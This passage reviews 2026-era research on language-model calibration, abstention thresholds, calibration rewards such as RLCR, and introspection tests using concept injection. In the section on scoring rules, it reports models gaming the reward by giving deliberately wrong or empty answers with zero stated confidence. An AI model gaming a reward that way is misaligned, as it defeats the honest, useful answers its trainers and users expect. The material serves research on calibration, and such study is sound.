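The proposal by Kalai and colleagues assumes that a model will adjust its behaviour to the threshold in the prompt. The four frontier models they tested abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

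Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined this more closely in open models. He tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training, along with exploratory models of up to 32 billion. He varied the stated threshold and, separately, whether the prompt included a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the share of 500 trivia questions on which the models abstained.

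| Model | Extra line | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | No | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| | Yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | No | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| | Yes | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | No | 9% | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| | Yes | 57% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The extra line had a large effect and the threshold almost none. Without the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% even made the 12 models abstain slightly less. The models also contradicted themselves by declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one, which a model with a fixed estimate of its chance of being right should never do. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for the worst model. The 91% abstention rate was mostly a response to the offer of a particular reply, rather than obedience to a strict rule.

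Models' poor estimates of their own accuracy can't fully explain these results. In a second experiment, Moon showed a model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain under the stated rule. He measured how much models responded to the threshold, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. The average was 0.04. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers without being given the probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by only about 3 percentage points.

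Training produced a fragile version of the skill. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to between 93% and 94%. A version trained at four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same sentence made it answer 93% of questions.

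### Leaving the decision to a separate filter

An operator can let the model answer every question and have software withhold answers whose estimated probability of being right is below the threshold. This avoids relying on the model to follow an instruction to abstain. Moon did this with P(True), rescaled using questions with known answers. The filter let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It clearly outscored the "I abstain" prompt at 50%, but the differences at the higher thresholds were small or uncertain. When he rescaled P(True) on one trivia set (TriviaQA) and applied it to another (PopQA), the filter scored worse at 75% than abstaining on every question.

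In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the filter by training a copy of Qwen3-14B on 8,000 of the original model's answers to predict which were right. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, this selector let through more answers on TriviaQA than a filter based on rescaled P(True) (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). Rewarding the answering model for good decisions about when to abstain gave no consistent improvement. On another question set, NQ-Open, the selector beat the P(True) filter but still scored below a system that never answers. As with probes, an operator should therefore check a filter on the kind of question that users will ask.

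### What happens inside small models

Some questions can't be answered because the information is missing or nobody knows it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers such questions. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions in one set are open questions with no definite answer, and those in another come with passages that don't contain the answer. In the third set, the researchers' unanswerable questions lack a supporting document.

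They measured the decision before the model wrote anything. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure", and they treated all others as beginning an answer. The margin is the difference between the highest raw scores in the two groups:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{best answer token}} - z_{\text{best abstention token}}$$

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched whether the model then answered or declined in 97.6% of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was zero or above on 27% of the unanswerable ones. In those cases the model tended to answer when it should have declined.

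The margin is the sum of contributions from the model's components, which are its attention heads and the processing blocks between them. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training with added pressure to open every gate, and again with pressure to close every gate. The components whose gates resisted this pressure, typically about 5% of the total, form what the researchers call the Commit-Abstain Circuit. Components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. The researchers conclude that a leaning towards an answer builds up first, and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

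Amplifying the components supports part of this account. When the researchers moderately strengthened the abstention components, models wrongly answered 20% of unanswerable questions, down from 30%, but needlessly abstained on 42% of answerable ones, up from 32%. Strengthening the answering components had the opposite effect. The results of removing components fit the account less well. Models answered more often without the abstention components, as expected, but they also answered more often without the answering components. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the answering components help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, and removing them did lower the AUROC by 0.17. The answering components therefore do more than push towards an answer, so the account of an early push and a late correction is at best a simplification.

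The circuit contains information that the models don't use. A small classifier trained on its components' contributions made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin alone. A similar classifier trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit also reached only 69%, so the gain didn't come just from training on labelled examples. Needless abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up the errors on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience. A model that has learned a fact wrongly may have no comparable internal signal.

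## Training models to state calibrated confidence

A filter can withhold doubtful answers, but it doesn't improve the model's own confidence estimates. Developers can train a model to state better confidence, which partly means undoing the effects of their own post-training. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still cite that report for the general claim that post-training harms calibration, but studies from 2026 show in more detail which parts of post-training do the harm.

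### What post-training does to confidence

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. The researchers used the average token probability of each answer as its confidence and counted the wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. Each table cell gives the base model's result first, then the tuned model's. The middle column is calculated from their counts.

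| Model | Wrong answers at 95% or above | Share of answers at 95% or above that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.10 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.04 → 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.07 → 0.37 |

Some of the increase in confident errors is unsurprising, because the tuned models also gave more right answers with high confidence. But a calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of the answers it gives at 95% confidence or above. All the base models met this standard, and none of the tuned ones did. Sampling didn't expose the tuned models' errors either, since semantic entropy separated their right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.78 for the base models.

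Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights and only a small part to the chat format. When they gave three tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models, the tuned models still made confident errors 4 to 14 times as often. But by their own counts, dropping the chat format removed about half of the increase in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B, so the format matters much more than they suggest. A finding from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) may explain why. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers, and less confident in the same answer when it comes from the user.

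Preference training can add to the problem. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for each pair is

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\,\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is how far training has shifted the log-probabilities in favour of the preferred response, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so there is always some pressure to widen the gap, even if the model has no knowledge that would justify it. On a Llama 3.1 model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, DPO raised the number of confident errors from 102 to 132. Huang and colleagues then capped $\beta\Delta$, with a lower cap where the original model was uncertain, and the number fell to 94. On Mistral-7B the cap removed 35% of confident errors after eight passes through the training data, but only 2% after one pass.

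Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always harm calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning gave an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning gave an ECE of 0.135 and barely changed the AUROC, from 0.806 before training to 0.809. DPO had a similar effect. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so supervised fine-tuning could teach the model how often each kind of answer was right, which it can't learn by imitating chat answers on other subjects.

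The effect also depends on when researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems. One imitated a larger model's correct solutions, one used reinforcement learning, and one wrote its own solutions while learning to match the larger model's token probabilities. Before any reasoning, the third version's token probabilities best predicted which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.64. The reinforcement-learning version scored 0.32, so it tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. Its confidence became useful partway through the reasoning, once it had committed to an approach. When the researchers took a vote among the most confident 10% of its finished solutions, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same procedure lowered the accuracy of the other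 two versions by about 5 points.

### Adding a price for false confidence

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.6 whether it states a confidence of 60% or 100%. The reward therefore does not encourage the model to state its confidence accurately, or to admit ignorance instead of guessing.

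Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

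The training algorithm samples 32 responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected Brier penalty is $(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$p - (p-q)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

At $p = 0.6$, a stated confidence of 0.6 earns a reward of $0.36 - 0 = 0.36$, while a confidence of 1 earns $0.36 - 0.16 = 0.20$. For any given answer, the best confidence to state is therefore the true probability that it is right. With that confidence, the reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. An answer that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.36, while one that is 30% likely earns 0.09. In theory, then, the penalty does not reduce accuracy.

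### How a scoring rule can reward wrong answers

The reward for being right is essential. Without it, a model with honest confidence would earn $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is below zero unless the outcome is certain. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and both its accuracy and its ECE were 0. The reward for being right can also be too small. If a right answer earned only 0.5, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would earn $0.15 - 0.21 = -0.06$ on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

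The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it can produce the same collapse even when a right answer earns the full point. It gives a right answer $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-q)$. With honest confidence the expected reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which at $p = 0.6$ is $0.6 - 0.673 = -0.073$. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns $\ln 1 = 0$. It is the better choice whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

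Damani and colleagues give a general condition for avoiding this problem. Let $S(p,1)$ be the penalty for stating confidence $p$ in an answer that is right, and $S(p,0)$ the penalty if the answer is wrong. More accurate answers always earn at least as much as less accurate ones if $S(p,1) - S(p,0)$ never exceeds the reward for being right. For the Brier score this difference is $1 - 2p$, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic score it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no fixed reward is large enough.

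They tested the prediction on a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. With the Brier score, Qwen2.5-7B reached an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic score, it almost always gave an invalid option with zero confidence, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. The prompt allowed the invalid option when the model was unsure, which made this strategy easy to find. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the logarithmic version didn't collapse and reached an accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

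### Results of RLCR

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six question sets it had not been trained on, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The separate classifier in the table is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

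| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR was almost as accurate as ordinary reinforcement learning and far better calibrated. Damani and colleagues' claim that ordinary training hurts calibration is true only for the unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, ordinary training reduced ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model got more answers right while its confidence stayed close to 100%. The final ECE equals the model's error rate, as it would if the model stated 100% confidence every time.

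Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the written analysis of its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Prompting the ordinary model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR worked better on some models than others. After the same HotpotQA training, the ECE was 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. On mathematics, RLCR and the separate classifier had the same ECE (0.10), but the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. An operator who can run a second model may therefore not need to retrain the first.

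### Separating reasoning from confidence

RLCR rewards the answer and the confidence together. The alternative is to train a model for accuracy first and then train only its confidence, which prevents it from improving its calibration score by giving worse answers. Damani and colleagues tried this on the ordinary reinforcement-learning model, applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The model's confidence roughly matched how often it was right overall, but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

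A later comparison was more favourable to separate training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ReDoubt, which freezes the reasoning and then trains the confidence. When Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics, ReDoubt was slightly worse calibrated than RLCR on mathematics (ECE 0.17 against 0.14) but better calibrated on other subjects (0.24 against 0.31), with similar AUROCs. The two comparisons used different models, training questions and algorithms, so they don't establish that either approach is better in general.

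Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep the joint reward but ask for two confidences, one in the reasoning ($c_r$) and one in the answer ($c_a$). They subtract an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer loses reward if the two confidences differ, and a wrong one loses reward for confidence in its reasoning. In the experiments, RLCR reduced accuracy despite the theory, which describes the best possible policy. Limited training may not reach that policy. On mathematics, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 59.5% right after ordinary reinforcement learning, 52.1% after RLCR and 56.7% after RL-ARC. RL-ARC also had the lowest ECE, at 0.25, compared with 0.29 for RLCR and 0.35 for ordinary training. RLCR reduced accuracy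 much less for Qwen2.5-7B (2 points) and Qwen3-8B (0.6 points).

However, the extra penalty means that a model no longer gets the highest reward by stating its honest confidence. If both weights are 1 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the reward is highest when the model states about 48% for the answer and 29% for the reasoning. Smaller weights cause a smaller bias. Lowering confidence will improve ECE on any test where models are overconfident, so part of RL-ARC's advantage may come from lower stated confidence overall.

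### Training on measured success rates

Developers can also train a model on the confidence it should have stated. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, using measured accuracy as the target. Cacioli tried a similar approach on Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on almost every trivia question. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set a target confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer and state the target confidence. He preregistered the procedure and the results that would make him stop.

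The registered version failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Cacioli had kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on false answers. Nearly all of these had a target confidence close to 95%, so the model saw almost no examples of low confidence and learned to state 95% every time.

He then trained on all 2,000 questions, a change he had not registered. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control version with randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The model almost always stated one of two values, 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77% of those it rated at 95%, so both values were about 18 points too extreme. Accuracy fell to 49.7%. It had fallen just as far in the first version, so training on wrong answers was probably not the main cause.

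Cacioli says his method distills self-consistency, the agreement among samples, into stated confidence, but his targets count correct answers rather than matching ones, so they require an answer key. The AUROC of 0.999 that he reports for the ten samples also requires the key. It shows that the questions the model usually gets right are the ones it gets right on another attempt, but a user without the answers couldn't calculate how often the samples were right. A target based on agreement alone would need no key, but it would teach the model to be confident in the mistakes it always repeats.

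### When a model never tries low confidence

The shortage of low-confidence examples also limits reinforcement learning, which can only reward values that the model states. Wang and colleagues use the term "confidence prior" for the distribution of stated confidence before this training. They sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. In each model, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%, and confidence was mostly high for both right and wrong answers.

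The mathematics explains why training is slow to change this. Suppose the model states confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that value earns an average reward $u_i$, and the average over all values is $J$. The push on the raw score of value $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the raw score. If the right confidence for a hard question is 20% but the model states 20% only once in a thousand responses, the factor $\pi_i$ makes the push towards it very small, however much better its reward is. If the model states 95% almost every time, the push away from 95% is small too, because $J$ is then almost equal to the reward for 95%.

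When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its confidence remained concentrated on a few values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard set of mathematics questions, than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The researchers report that AUROC did not improve during training, yet in their final tests, average AUROC across eight mathematics benchmarks was 0.72 before training and 0.82 after. The prior appears to limit what the model learns, but it doesn't prevent learning.

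Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each response is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 responses are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. These targets average 0.6, the model's success rate, but also teach the model to distinguish its better responses from its worse ones. Because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1, the researchers select equal numbers of responses for each target value. All the selected responses are used to train the model to state its confidence, but only the correct ones are used to train its reasoning.

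Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five methods tested, on mathematics and on other subjects. Accuracy also rose slightly. Supervised training alone lowered ECE on subjects other than mathematics from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC there fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model became more cautious without getting better at recognising its errors.

### What carries over to unfamiliar questions

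The next table compares results on the kind of question used in training with results on other kinds. Different papers use different test questions, so results are comparable only within a row or between rows from the same paper.

| Method and model | Training questions | ECE, familiar → unfamiliar | AUROC, familiar → unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B (Damani and colleagues) | HotpotQA | 0.03 → 0.21 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
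| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B (Damani and colleagues) | Mathematics | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.67 → 0.60 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B (Lee and Lee) | Mathematics | 0.16 → 0.22 | 0.76 → 0.66 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B (Lee and Lee) | Mathematics | 0.15 → 0.17 | 0.83 → 0.69 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B (Wang and colleagues) | Mathematics | 0.14 → 0.31 | 0.82 → 0.69 |
| CalibSFT and RLCR, Qwen3-8B (Wang and colleagues) | Mathematics | 0.09 → 0.18 | 0.86 → 0.71 |

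Even the worst of these results on unfamiliar questions is much better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which had an ECE between 0.46 and 0.52 on the same tests. Some of what the models learn is therefore general, but an ECE of about 0.2 is still too high for a user to trust a stated 90%. The transfer in the HotpotQA row is more useful because RLCR ranked its answers almost as well on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones. It mainly got its overall level of confidence wrong, which an operator could correct with a modest number of labelled examples. After mathematics training, the ranking also got worse, which rescaling can't fix.

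Training on a narrow subject can also make a model's answers less accurate. Damani and colleagues trained one version on mathematics after a short round of supervised training, and its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a prompt instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. When the researchers repeatedly sampled the HotpotQA-trained model on unfamiliar questions, it still gave high confidence to several incompatible answers, so its confidences added up to more than 1. The sums were closer to 1 than those of the model trained only for correctness.

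All these experiments trained models with at most 8 billion parameters on questions with short, checkable answers. On long tasks, where the frontier models in earlier tests were most overconfident, a developer would have to wait for the whole task to finish before scoring a single statement of confidence.

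## Whether models can observe their own internal states

A model that states 60% confidence may be drawing on something in its own activations. It may also be judging the answer it has just written, as any reader could, or relying on general knowledge, such as that language models often get obscure dates wrong. Any of these can produce an accurate report, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has observed its own internal state. Researchers therefore alter an internal state to see whether the report changes, or test whether a model knows something about itself that an outside observer doesn't.

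The best evidence comes from artificial experiments in which researchers alter a model's activations. Some models can detect the change before their text shows any sign of it. Models can also predict or describe their own behaviour, though mostly after special training. There is much less evidence that they can observe the states that arise in ordinary use, or identify which words influenced an answer.

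### Two definitions and the temperature test

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They asked Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether their sampling temperature was high or low. In their examples, the reports were correct at both low and high settings. These cases meet the definition because the temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the report.

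*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition is too generous. Someone who reads a thermometer can correctly say that they have a fever, but they haven't learned it by introspection. Under the paper's stricter definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a more reliable process than any that a third party could use with the same or less computation. This advantage is called privileged access.

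They repeated the temperature test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 21 settings from 0 to 2. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence and others for a crazy one. The models almost always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, the models also judged the temperature behind sentences that other models had written. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and their accuracy was no better than guessing.

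The models therefore have no privileged access to their temperature. They also do badly by Comsa and Shanahan's definition, since their reports are no more accurate than guesses, even if a few are right. But temperature is a hard test because the software applies it after the network has computed its scores, so models can detect it only from the words already drawn. Failing this test is weak evidence about whether models can observe states that do exist in their activations.

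### Predicting and describing learned behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for privileged access by training one model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations, and training a second model to predict the first one's responses from examples of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better, so it may have been using information that its behaviour doesn't reveal. However, this advantage often appeared only in simple settings and did not consistently extend to tasks unlike those in the training.

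Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model that predicts its own behavior better than another model does need not be introspecting. Two models with different training data may differ in many ways, and the second may just be worse at learning the first one's habits. A fairer comparison is with a nearly identical model, which they made using 21 open models that had no special training in self-prediction.

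Song, Hu and Mahowald tested whether language models have privileged access to their own probabilities. A model that has learned how verbs agree with their subjects should assign a higher probability to "the keys are here" than to "the keys is here". The researchers also asked the models directly which sentences were grammatical. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The researchers found no such advantage, either for grammar or in a test of word prediction. This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, whose models had been trained to predict themselves.

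Some models can describe what they have learned, even without any training in self-description. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One character, for example, might choose between washing machines by giving a certain weight to each of five attributes, including noise and price. The researchers chose the weights at random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense, and never stated them in the training. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state each character's weights.

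After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with the implied ones. After 3,000 steps, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model therefore learned to describe its choices accurately much later than it learned to choose well. Accurate self-description also depended on model size, as versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well but stated weights that were negatively correlated with their choices.

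A model's description of itself might be accurate even if it has a different internal source from the model's choices. Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to describing, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate descriptions and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. This fits the idea that accurate descriptions draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. But all the accurate models came from the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier one, so other changes between the checkpoints may explain some of the difference.

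### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for introspection without relying on training by changing the activations directly. To count as introspection, he requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without that influence passing through the model's own written output. This last condition excludes the temperature test. He also requires the model to register the state internally before putting it into words, though he acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

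To obtain a vector for a concept such as bread, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the vector to the activations at one layer while the model worked on an unrelated prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the concept vector and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. The researchers told the model that they might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A response counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because an injected concept tends to appear in the model's text, and the model can then infer the injection from that text. In one trial the model denied any injection, wrote the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of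 a sentence about something else, and then changed its answer.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best in these experiments at Anthropic, which predate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The models often missed weak injections, and very strong ones made their responses incoherent.

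The same vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which is evidence against the injection simply making the model say "yes" to anything. Lindsey also tested whether the model was claiming to detect a thought as a pretext for mentioning the concept. He used a prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18%. Detection fell more when he removed the explanation from the prompt and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. Only 2 of 50 responses then suggested awareness of the injected concept.

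Another of his experiments is closer to ordinary use. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. When he also injected the word's concept into the activations before the reply, the model tended to say the word was intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model must have used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own.

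### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence of introspection than detecting the injection, because adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" anyway. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of trials and Llama in 4% to 32%, but neither named the right concept in more than 14%. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. These rates exclude incoherent responses, so they aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%.

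"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The wrong guesses had no apparent connection with the injected concept and tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. These guesses alone don't rule out that the models sometimes perceive the concept, because any trial in which a model did perceive it would count as correct. Stronger evidence is that Qwen mentioned the injected concept far less often when the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer. This suggests that many correct guesses came from the injection's continuing influence on the output.

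Hints also affected the two abilities differently. When the researchers put the concept word into Qwen's previous reply, its rate of naming the concept correctly rose from 6% to 24% at one layer, while its detection rate rose by at most 11 percentage points at any layer.

Lederman and Mahowald also used stricter controls than Lindsey's, asking questions that resembled the injection prompt but whose answer was clearly no. At many layers, Qwen reported an injection in another model as often as in itself, which suggests that the prompt biases its answers. Even at a layer where it mostly reported injections in itself, 29% of its coherent responses affirmed that it felt it had hands, and 16% affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injection more often than either of these, so it does detect some injections, but the raw rate of reports overstates how often.

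Other experiments suggest that models may perceive more than a vague disturbance. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on injections that the researchers had removed before it generated any text. Lederman and Mahowald object that this design doesn't clearly distinguish recognizing a concept from a lingering increase in the concept's probability caused by the injection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked three models to identify which of ten tokens had received an injection. All three did better than the 10% expected from guessing, even when the researchers shuffled the position labels. Accuracy was low when the researchers placed the concept word itself at a position instead of using an injection, so the models weren't just looking for an unusual word.

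### What training contributes

Base models can't detect injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared after direct preference optimisation, when the model reported injections 9.8 percentage points more often in trials that had one than in trials that didn't. After the earlier supervised fine-tuning stage, it had reported them 11.5 points less often in trials that had one. Training on preference pairs from any of several subjects produced the ability, but not when the researchers shuffled which response was preferred.

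Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's detection of injected thoughts to two groups of features, which are patterns in its activations. One group, the gates, promotes a default answer of "no". The other responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the gates. On this account, the model has learned to deny having injected thoughts, and a disturbance stops the denial. Naming the injected concept relies mostly on different mechanisms in later layers.

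This process still gives the model information that a reader of the text lacks, so it meets the main requirement for privileged access. In Gemma's ordinary state, however, only its positive reports are informative. It detected 10.8% of fairly weak injections and gave no false alarms. If half of all trials contain an injection, a "no" therefore lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 47%.

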